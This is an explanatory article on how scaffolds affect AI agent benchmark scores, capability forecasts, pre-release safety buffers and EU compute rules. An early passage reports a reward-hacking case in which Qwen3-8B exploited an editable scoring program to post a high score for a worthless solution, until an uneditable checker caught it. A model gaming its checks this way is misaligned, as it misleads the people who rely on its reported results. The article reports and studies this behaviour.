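Training can even teach a model to organise a team of agents. DeepSeek rewarded V4.1-Flash for delegating work and communicating with other agents, and penalised long chains of steps in which each had to wait for the one before. The model learns when to start another agent and what to tell it. The scaffold still has to create that agent, deliver the messages and give both agents access to the same files.

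Some parts of a scaffold therefore can't move into the weights, however much training a developer does. A model needs outside software to bring it new information and to carry out its actions. It also needs checks that it cannot change. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pack circles into a square and deliberately gave it an editable scoring program that did not check whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside the square. The model exploited this to score 35.5 with a solution that was worth nothing. A second scoring program, which the model could not edit, exposed the difference. The system then accepted only changes that brought the first program closer to the second. After two such repairs, the model found a valid packing that scored 2.636, as good as the best known result that Luo and colleagues cite.

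## Estimates from leaderboards and published scores

Published scores cover hundreds of combinations of models and scaffolds, many more than controlled experiments can test at a time. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate from these scores how much scaffolding contributes. This is difficult because two entries for the same model usually differ in more than the scaffold. Different teams produced them, often months apart and with different settings.

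### Gains converted into training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a quiz may reflect very different amounts of improvement. To put such gains on one scale, Davidson and colleagues calculate the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the enhancement.
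3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to score p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first. The gain is C′/C.

Suppose a model scores 40 per cent, a new scaffold raises this to 47, and every tenfold increase in training compute adds b = 10 points. Then

C′/C = 10^((p* − p)/b) = 10^0.7 ≈ 5

On a benchmark where a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the same improvement would give a compute-equivalent gain of 10^1.4 ≈ 25. A large gain can therefore mean that an enhancement is very good, or that bigger models hardly help with the task.

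Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running experiments. Those results rarely include enough models for the third step, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a smaller model with the enhancement that outperformed a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Among the scaffolds in their summary, only the tree-searching agent LATS has a numerical estimate. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3.5 in LATS did better than GPT-4 given a few worked examples. They estimate that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain is more than 10.

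The 80-fold running cost of LATS may be worth paying for someone who needs to answer one hard question, since the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. But a company that answers millions of requests would pay the extra cost on every one. The comparison also assumes that compute explains the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI may have changed the data and the fine-tuning as well.

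The estimate for LATS on HotpotQA, compared with the ReAct loop, is about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this figure very uncertain. It comes from a line drawn through two data points, and because a line fits any two points perfectly, there was no way to check from the data whether a line was the right shape.

Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5, and some above 20, but each figure depends heavily on the benchmark. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of about 9 on some mathematics problems, more than 67 on a letter-joining exercise, and less on other tests. Its gains were smaller with more recent models. Toolformer gained more than 20 on factual questions but nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

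The models behind these estimates, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM, are now several generations old. Multiplying the gains together also doesn't predict what several enhancements would achieve at once. Davidson and colleagues leave open how large that combined effect is and how the gains change as models grow.

### Models against scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, returned to the question with newer agents and measured in price instead of training compute. Their data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models on nine benchmarks and records accuracy and cost. Most of the benchmarks have two scaffolds, one built specifically for that benchmark, usually by people outside HAL, and a generalist one that HAL's team wrote to find out whether the specialised ones were worth their complexity (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*,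 2025). In the generalist scaffold, the model takes every action, including searching the web, by writing Python code.

Gundlach and colleagues took 18 models and fitted a regression of this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln(price) + benchmark effect + (model effect or scaffold effect)

Here p is the accuracy. The transformation on the left gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale: going from 94 to 95 per cent changes it by 0.19, but going from 50 to 51 per cent changes it by only 0.04. With only price and the benchmark as predictors, the regression explained about half of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the scaffolds to this regression improved the fit more than adding the models did.

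Because the regression adjusts for price, this result reflects value for money more than ability. Better models tend to cost more, so the adjustment probably removes some of the difference between models.

The largest differences were in cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialised one could give the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so in this extreme case changing the scaffold cut the price as much as two years of progress would. They took the hundredfold saving from a curve of the best accuracy at each price, so the two scaffolds may have been using different models.

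The researchers stress that all of these effects depend on the baseline. Many of the specialised scaffolds would have looked far better if they had been compared with one that allowed no tool calls. Even the generalist scaffold seems a poor baseline for coding. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026), which also draws conclusions for investors, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini with little reasoning solved 6 per cent of a 50-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified in the generalist scaffold and 54 per cent in SWE-agent. The 48-point gap is at least as much evidence that the generalist scaffold is weak as that SWE-agent is strong.

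The same problem affects Donahue's main result, a median gap of 15.6 points across 64 pairs of scores, each pair from a single model. Most pairs come from HAL. For SWE-bench, Donahue compared each model's highest-scoring system with its lowest, which makes the gaps larger than those between typical scaffolds.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 task attempts from HAL without adjusting for price. They found about even odds that models accounted for more of the variation than scaffolds did, and an 84 per cent probability that scaffolds had more influence than models on which tasks an agent solved. A change of scaffold can therefore help with some tasks and hurt with others while the overall score barely changes.

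The share of variation explained by scaffolds depends on which scaffolds and models are in the sample, so better data would not produce a single fixed value. In Dan and colleagues' controlled test of three coding scaffolds, the scaffold explained much less of the variation than the model did. HAL's sample includes a scaffold in which some models can hardly repair software at all.

### How Claude Code overturned a CORE-Bench score

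In late 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench Hard, below the 51 per cent of the older Opus 4.1. HAL ran both models in CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold it used to make comparisons between models fair. Nicholas Carlini later tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. HAL's team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

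| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Grading errors had lowered the score further. The benchmark had rejected some correct answers because of tiny rounding differences, and others because the question allowed more than one interpretation. One task had become impossible because its data was no longer online. After the team corrected these faults, Opus 4.5 reached 95 per cent in Claude Code. Nobody had noticed the errors when the best agents scored about 20 per cent, since few agents got far enough to encounter them.

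Changing the scaffold also changed the models' ranking. Opus 4.1 went from first of the four to last, and Opus 4.5 from third to first. Kendall's τ, a common measure of such changes, is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Two of the six pairs here kept their order and four switched, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 ≈ −0.33.

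CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks and Opus 4.1 lost about four. The gain is too large to plausibly be chance, but the loss could be chance if repeated runs vary as much as they did in Liu and Han's coding tests. Donahue's claim that Claude Code won with every Claude generation tested omits Opus 4.1.

HAL's team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. METR's later comparison fits the second explanation somewhat better, because Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain ReAct loop as in Claude Code. But METR used different tasks, and nobody seems to have tested the two explanations directly. HAL's team designed the leaderboard on the assumption that one scaffold could serve all models, and now says this may no longer hold.

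### Splitting the variation between model and scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. To test this, they split the variance of the scores into three parts:

total variance = variance between models + variance between scaffolds + interaction

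The first two parts compare averages. The interaction is the remainder, and it is large when a scaffold helps one model more than another. An invented example with two models and two scaffolds shows the calculation.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 64 | 57 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Average | 51 | 61 | 56 |

The models' averages are each 1 point from the overall average of 56, so the variance between models is 1² = 1. The scaffolds' averages are each 5 points from it, so the variance between scaffolds is 5² = 25. If the two effects simply added up, model A would score 56 + 1 − 5 = 52 in scaffold 1. It scores 50, which is 2 points less, and the other three scores also differ by 2 points from what adding the effects would predict, so the variance from the interaction is 2² = 4. The total variance is 30, of which the scaffold accounts for 25. Model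 B is ahead in scaffold 1 and model A in scaffold 2, so if a leaderboard used only one scaffold, the choice of scaffold would determine which model ranked first.

Zhang and colleagues ran a grid of this kind on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

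| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

By the method above, differences between scaffolds account for about 88 per cent of the variance in this table, differences between models for 3 per cent, and the interaction between the two for the rest. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the variance across scaffolds for each of the three models and average the results, which gives 18.48. The same calculation across models for each scaffold gives 2.37, so the ratio is 7.8. Both averages include the interaction.

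This ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds Zhang and colleagues included in the grid. They chose the three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were almost equal (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the variance between models was bound to be small. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every scaffold would reduce the ratio from 7.8 to about 0.2. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to models of comparable ability. This limit excludes such a case but also makes the thesis partly true by construction. They concede that they have no measure of comparable ability that is independent of scaffolds.

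They also made the minimal scaffold deliberately bare. Excluding it lowers the ratio to about 3.3, which is still well above 1, and the improvement from the second scaffold to the third was as large as 9 points for GLM-5.1. But in Liu and Han's comparison of established coding agents, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold. The scaffold seems to matter more when the scaffolds range from crude to careful and the models are similar in capability. For someone choosing between finished products, the model may matter more.

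The order of two models changed in six of the nine possible comparisons between scaffolds. In each reversal, the lead was 2.5 points or less in at least one of the scaffolds, and in some it was half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point, so the order may be fairly stable on these 100 problems, but leads this small don't show which model would do better on other problems.

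Zhang and colleagues also answer some objections that are more about principle than data. One is that better models will soon manage without an elaborate scaffold. They reply that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved, which is true, though not all of the added code is meant to improve performance. Another objection is that evaluators could agree on one standard scaffold. They accept this as a valid method if people treat the resulting ranking as specific to that scaffold. A third is that people use complete agents, so separating the model from its scaffold is artificial. That is often true for buyers, but developers also use scores to decide which model to build on, so they need to know whether a model would keep its advantage in their own scaffold.

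### The spread on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has the longest record of one model running in many scaffolds. The table below shows published scores that Guo and colleagues collected for several models, excluding scores from the model companies' own closed scaffolds.

| Model | Scaffolds | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
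| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 |

Guo and colleagues' table puts Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in one row, with a range of 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. The lower figure is for Opus 4 and the upper one is for Opus 4.5, so the 4.4-point difference is partly due to a better model. When separated, the two models fit a clear pattern in which scaffold choice matters less as models improve.

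The pattern is weaker than it looks, partly because the gap between the best and worst scores tends to widen as more scaffolds are tested. Six random draws from a normal distribution have on average about 2.2 times the range of two. The 20-point spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also probably mixes two versions of the model. Its lowest score is dated 20 June 2024, while the entries that specify a version use one from 22 October. The other five scores lie between 49.0 and 53.6 per cent. Reasoning settings differ as well. In mini-swe-agent, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent with extended reasoning and 74.4 per cent with a medium setting, a larger gap than between its two scaffolds.

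A larger sample has similar problems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions to the same benchmark and found Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds, with scores from 33.6 to 63.4 per cent. Only 61 of the submissions had a single usable model label. A scaffold from the software company EPAM appears three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems. The scaffold evidently changed between submissions under the same name, and the model version may have changed too.

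Liu and colleagues then estimated separate effects for scaffolds and models from 20 combinations. The gap between best and worst was 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models, so the two were of similar importance. The fit was very close (R² = 0.989), but that is expected when a regression estimates 16 numbers from 20 scores. In six of nine tests, the advantage of one scaffold over another also depended on the model. Agentless, for instance, scored lower than EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but higher with GPT-4o.

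On Terminal-Bench 2.0, recent models' scores still vary widely between scaffolds. Among the 20 models that Guo and colleagues found with results from at least three scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0 per cent in Claude Code to 76.4 in the Meta-Harness scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4 to 80.2. Part of the Opus gap may be overfitting, since the Meta-Harness search used the same tasks that produced its final score. Even so, the gap on SWE-bench Verified has nearly disappeared perhaps more because good models have little room left to improve on that benchmark than because they depend less on their scaffolds.

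### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A scaffold that raised every model's score by the same amount would not change the ranking. Gundlach and colleagues found something close to this on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, where a specialised scaffold made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The rankings under the two GAIA scaffolds had a Kendall's τ of 0.17, which means that two models chosen at random had only about a 58 per cent chance of being in the same order under both. On SciCode, another scientific programming test, the ranking stayed largely the same.

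*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that predictions of rank stay accurate when the scaffold changes while predictions of scores get much worse. The study aimed to make benchmarks cheaper by running only some of their tasks. Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used one scaffold, used the remaining agents to choose a subset of tasks, and then used that subset to rank the agents that had been set aside. With the best methods, this ranking agreed with the full benchmark on about 90 per cent of pairs of agents.

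Both of those rankings come from the same scaffold. The study shows that tasks that separate good agents from bad ones in some scaffolds usually do so in another, which helps save money. It does not test whether a model that is ahead in one scaffold stays ahead in another.

Hardy and colleagues tested this and found that the answer depended on the benchmark. Their measure of agreement between scaffolds, which would be 1 if scaffolds always ranked the models alike, ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The high value for CORE-Bench is compatible with the reversal among the four Claude models, because the data cover 34 models, from weak to strong, and a scaffold can easily rearrange four similar models without much changing the overall ranking.

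They also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models rather than complete agents. If σ²_M is the variance of the models' lasting differences, σ²_MA the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n the number of scaffolds tested, then with an unlimited number of tasks the reliability would be

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n)

If the two variances are equal, this is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four, and adding tasks cannot raise it further. On HAL's benchmarks, the reliability for models was between 0.15 and 0.84, and unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.10. The reliability for complete agents, where a good match between model and scaffold counts as part of what is being ranked, was between 0.94 and 0.99.

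A leaderboard that is highly reliable over a wide range of agents may still rank the top ones in the wrong order. The best thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified are within 8.8 points of one another. Liu and colleagues compared each agent with the next one down by counting the problems that only one of the two had solved. None of the 29 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 problems distinguish them.

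Small tests can also exaggerate the instability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and found that GPT-4o's score fell from 66.7 per cent in one scaffold to 40.0 in another. Each task was worth 6.7 points, and each agent tried each task only once. One of the four scaffolds puts worked examples in the prompt. HAL's team had excluded this scaffold from its results because the examples overlapped with the test in the airline version of τ-bench.

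Combining benchmarks gives a more reliable ranking. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over HAL's nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of its model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimated each model's ability from all nine benchmarks, accounting for the scaffolds. These estimates matched the rankings on four outside benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with a mean τ of 0.79 instead of 0.46, though some of those comparisons involved only six or seven models. For many pairs of adjacent models in the combined ranking, the probability that the higher-ranked model was better was still close to 50%.

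## Scaffolding in capability forecasts and safety thresholds

A published score measures a model in a scaffold that already exists. People who forecast AI progress, or who decide whether a model is safe to release, also have to allow for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

### AutoGPT and the hopes of 2023

In the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, two small programs convinced many people that a good scaffold might be nearly all that GPT-4 lacked. AutoGPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, had GPT-4 list tasks, put them in order and carry them out. It also gave GPT-4 plug-ins for browsing the web and a memory outside the model. BabyAGI, which a venture capitalist made by having GPT-4 write the code, worked similarly. Fortune (2023) reported that people could use such software to plan and run a marketing campaign, and AutoGPT became the top project on GitHub.

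Herd (2023), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, thought these loops might "fan the sparks of AGI in GPT-4 into a fire" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd compared a bare model to a person who is fluent in language but has no goals, self-direction or memory of events. Scaffolds were starting to add all three. These abilities strengthen one another in people, so Herd expected the same in agents. In similar discussions, one participant put the chance of reaching general intelligence through better scaffolding at 5 to 25 per cent, and another thought it more likely than not that GPT-4 itself would reach about human level in the right scaffold.

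Early results were poor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* (2023) reported that the program had accomplished almost nothing so far, because it got distracted, went in loops and left work half finished. Mowshowitz still expected large gains, since nobody had yet tried the obvious improvements. One person who replied to Herd had used both programs for several days and found that they went off course even when writing blog posts from a list. This user concluded that ordinary chats owed much of their success to a person's constant small corrections.

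People who replied to Herd disagreed about what these failures meant. Thane Ruthenis argued that if GPT-4 had the necessary ability, even a crude loop should bring it out, so the failure counted against the whole approach. Others thought the details of the loop mattered a great deal. Roger Dearnaley suggested the loop would work much better with a model trained for the purpose.

Dearnaley's suggestion has held up best. Useful agents arrived, but they run on newer models. On SWE-bench Verified, the best of three published scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, is 38.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 scores between 74 and 77 per cent in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold hardly more complicated than AutoGPT. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* credits reinforcement learning with making such agents possible. It illustrates the weakness of pure imitation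 with a racing game, in which a researcher named Ross trained a neural network to copy his driving. The car drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off the track. Each small mistake put it in positions a good driver rarely reaches, so the network had few examples of how to recover. A model that has mostly learned to imitate text can go wrong in a long task for the same reason.

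### Unhobbling as a separate driver of progress

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) included gains of this kind in a general forecast of AI progress. It names three drivers: more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", which means removing limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Aschenbrenner estimated that the first two each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute every year. Unhobbling adds further gains that are harder to measure on the same scale. It includes scaffolds, tools and step-by-step reasoning, but also training from human feedback.

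Counting unhobbling separately helps, because a forecast based only on training compute would leave out its gains. But the category includes changes to both the scaffold s and the weights θ, and most users of a released model can change only the scaffold. A forecast of what today's models will be able to do in two years therefore needs an estimate of the gains from scaffolding alone.

Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate a yearly rate. They wanted to know how much more capable an openly released or stolen model would become as people kept building on it. They collected compute-equivalent gains for techniques published from 2020 to 2023, and reduced them by judgement to fit an imaginary average task. Techniques overlap, so they discounted all but the largest of the five category totals. With the totals sorted from highest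 (C₀) to lowest (C₄), the combined gain is

C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They set M to 0.6, again by judgement. Their totals for October 2023 are 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools, which gives a combined gain of about 45,000. Scaffolding contributes a factor of only 44^0.216, or about 2.3. The combined gain depends heavily on M. It would be about 1,200 with M = 0.3 and about 860 million with M = 1.

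A straight line fitted to Lifland and colleagues' combined totals rises tenfold a year, before any adjustment. The total for scaffolding rose from 2 in July 2022 to 44 in October 2023, but a single tree-searching agent, LATS, raised it from 7 to 44. One technique is not enough to establish a trend. Lifland and colleagues say that the data are insufficient and that the work contains a lot of guesswork.

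### A forecast that can now be checked

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by forecasting benchmark scores directly, once for simple scaffolds and once for the best available. Their method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. If t is a model's release date, its predicted rating is

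z = ct + d

The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

To test the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores from the release date in one step. A version that replaced the Arena rating with a combined score from several benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2, but fewer leading models had the necessary results. None of the six benchmarks tested agents, so the results were only indirect evidence that the method would work for agents.

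The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in one simple scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. The table compares both forecasts with the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| SWE-bench Verified | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the forecast was made | about 33% | 62.2% |
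| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74 to 77% in mini-swe-agent | about 81%, as reported by Anthropic |
| Forecast date for reaching 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |

Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast, which assumed elaborate scaffolds, was about 6 points too high, a good result for a prediction made a year ahead. Their low forecast, which assumed simple scaffolds, was at least 20 points too low. They expected a 33-point gap between the two, and the actual gap was 4 to 7 points.

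The forecasters had warned that their predictions did not account for the recent practice of training models to reason at length before answering. That training probably explains much of the error, since a model that plans and checks its own work needs less help from a scaffold. Ratings from short chats may also fail to reflect improvements in long coding tasks. Another part of the error comes from the scaffold, which stopped after 50 messages, while some models take more than 100 steps in mini-swe-agent. In early 2026, OpenAI argued that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier, because many of the unsolved problems had faulty tests and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

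For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts for January 2026 were much closer together, at 55 and 66 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this to how little work had gone into scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap between published scores may therefore mean only that few people have tried to build better scaffolds.

### One-off gains and faster trends

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that agents can complete with a given reliability, are now a common basis for forecasts. METR treats them as reasonable lower bounds. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR's paper on time horizons notes that better elicitation can make a very large difference. METR had put two to three engineer-weeks into tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less into the others. When METR later compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, neither product was clearly better, so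 for the models in that comparison the bound may be fairly close to what good scaffolds could achieve at the time.

How much this matters for a forecast depends on whether scaffolds raise the trend line once or keep making it steeper. Suppose that the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months as models improve. After t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

A scaffold that multiplies every model's horizon by g brings each later milestone forward by d log₂ g months, however distant the milestone is. If scaffolds instead keep improving, and by themselves would double the horizon every s months, the formula becomes

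h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d + t/s)

and the time saved grows with the distance to the milestone.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, provides realistic starting values. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete 15-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time, and estimates a doubling time of 4.5 months. The scaffold effects in the table are invented.

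| Assumption | Time until tasks of one working month (167 hours) | Time until tasks of two working years (4,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Only models improve | 42 months | 63 months |
| One new scaffold doubles the horizon at the start | 38 months | 58 months |
| Scaffolds double the horizon once a year | 31 months | 46 months |

The single new scaffold saves 4.5 months in both columns. Steady scaffold progress saves about 11 months for the nearer milestone and 17 for the more distant one.

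Measured trends already include some scaffold progress, because evaluators improve their scaffolds over time. A forecaster who adds an allowance for scaffolds to such a trend may count the same gains twice. Uneven elicitation can also distort the trend. If the true horizon of the newest models doubles four times in 24 months, the doubling time is 6 months. If evaluators also give only the last model a scaffold that doubles its horizon, they will measure five doublings and a doubling time of 4.8 months. Underestimating every model's horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time correct.

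Lifland and Jurkovic do not give scaffolds a separate growth rate. Their first method extends METR's trend, and so assumes that progress will keep coming from the same mix of model and scaffold improvements. Their second starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and counts results from best-of-K, a scaffold that makes several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. With best-of-K, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, close to the median of 0.66 for human experts given eight hours. They excluded one task because a model could too easily succeed at it by luck, and best-of-K would have rewarded that luck.

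Real research projects often have no scoring program, so best-of-K would not work on them. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore add time for agents to learn to work without such feedback, based partly on how much RE-Bench scores fall without best-of-K. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's median estimate is 6 months, Jurkovic's is 3 months, and the median among the professional forecasters they consulted is 18 months. This is a sensible way to handle a scaffold gain that may not carry over to real work, but the spread of estimates shows that its size is very uncertain.

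Both methods forecast when AI will be able to do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. In May 2025, Lifland moved the median date from 2027 to 2029 for the first method and from 2028 to 2030 for the second. The forecasters published a revised model at the end of that year. A forecaster could also start from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one lab. That estimate would cover the lab's models and scaffolds together, so the forecaster would need no separate assumption about scaffolds but couldn't tell how much they contribute.

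### Will models still need elaborate scaffolds?

In the coming years, models may take over most of what scaffolds do now. Developers have already trained models to reason step by step and to use tools, and the low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was wrong largely because a plain loop had become enough. Gundlach and colleagues also mention that future models might write whatever tools they need during a task. There may also be little room left for better scaffold designs. In that case, scaffolds would give a short burst of progress as developers settle on the best ones, then very little.

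Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds are more likely to stay as important as they are now, or become more important, than to become less important. They expect companies to put more computing power into designing scaffolds and to combine several models for longer and more complex work. They also expect model and scaffold to improve together when one company controls both, as Anthropic does with Claude and Claude Code. They admit that their data can't show whether scaffolds have improved over time, so this forecast is a judgement rather than an extrapolation.

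Davidson and colleagues suspect that majority voting and best-of-n are one-time gains, because there may not be a much better way to choose among finished answers. Tools, prompts and agent designs seem to have more room for improvement. They also found that larger models often gain more from an enhancement than smaller ones. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use their tools at all. A scaffold that is useless with one model may therefore become worthwhile with a more capable one.

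Both expectations can be right, for different tasks. The coding and GAIA experiments suggested that the advantage of an elaborate scaffold tends to shrink on tasks that models mostly solve, but it may stay large on harder ones. It is therefore reasonable to assume that simple and elaborate scaffolds will come to perform similarly when making a forecast about an existing benchmark, but risky when making one about the longest tasks that any agent can do.

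### Tests before release and the safety buffer

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release can only use scaffolds that exist at the time, so the test may miss abilities that later scaffolds make possible. The danger is greatest when capable models have gone a long time without good scaffolds, which Mowshowitz called an "agent overhang". He welcomed AutoGPT because he thought people were going to turn models into agents anyway, and it was safer for them to start while the models were weak, so that problems would appear gradually.

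Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best available enhancements and treat the result as a lower bound. They also propose a safety buffer, with protective measures beginning below the level of ability considered dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and a warning threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

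The size of such a buffer is easiest to measure in odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. If a success rate of 50 per cent (odds of 1) would be dangerous, a cut-off at 10 per cent (odds of 1/9) leaves room for later scaffolds to improve the odds ninefold. The difference between 33 and 62.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 3.3-fold improvement in odds, well within the buffer. But one of the automatically designed scaffolds described earlier raised a small Qwen model's success at finding faults in sensor data from 0.6 to 89.4 per cent, improving the odds about 1,400 times, which is more than any practical cut-off would have allowed for. The original scaffold lacked tools and rules that the task required, so testing with suitable tools from the start is better protection in such a case.

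A buffer also delays or restricts models that would have been safe without it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller buffer if they monitor how customers use a model and block risky enhancements. This works only while the developer controls access. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model, so its buffer has to cover every scaffold people will build for as long as they use the model.

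Scaffolds can also leak. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code in March 2026, and that companies focus much less on protecting scaffolds than on protecting weights. A leaked scaffold could improve many models at once if it works well with any model, but if it suits only one, a thief would need that model's weights too.

### How the rules treat scaffolding and fine-tuning

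Many rules for advanced AI depend on the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider must then evaluate it and reduce serious risks. BlueDot Impact notes that training computation becomes a less useful guide to a model's abilities if users can add scaffolds after release.

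Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out how much computation that was, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold for that class of model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a company modifying GPT-4 would have to use nearly 7 × 10²⁴ to become the provider.

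| Change to a released model | Training computation, compared with the original | Does the modifier become the model's provider? |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffold, tools or prompts | none | No |
| Typical fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey | less than 1% | No |
| Training on cleaned scientific text, as for Google's Minerva | about 10% | No |
| Large-scale retraining | more than a third | Yes |

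The test is easy to apply, and it spares small companies duties they would struggle to carry out. But it poorly measures how much a model's abilities have changed. The smallest Minerva model, with 8 billion weights, did better on hard mathematics problems than the original PaLM model with 540 billion, yet its extra training would fall far below the limit. A scaffold can never reach the limit, however much capability it adds, because the extra computation it uses is not training.

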